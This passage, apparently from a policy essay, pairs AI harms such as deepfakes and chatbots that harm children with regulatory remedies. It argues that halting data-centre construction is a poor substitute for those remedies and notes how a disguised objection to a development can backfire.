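| Deepfakes | Labelling rules, and penalties for fraud |
| Chatbots that harm children | Safety standards, and liability for companies |
| Corporate power | Competition law, and an end to special tax breaks |

A halt to construction is a poor substitute for these policies. People could still use existing data centres to make deepfakes, while a new one meant for hospital records could not open. Supporters might reply that a halt would press companies to accept the other rules. That is plausible, but it is an argument about bargaining power, and they should weigh that pressure against the loss of useful projects.

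Disguising an objection can also backfire. If the novelist talks only about asthma, the developer may fit catalysts, win approval and still pay her nothing. If she talks only about water, the developer may switch to dry cooling, which could do more harm overall.
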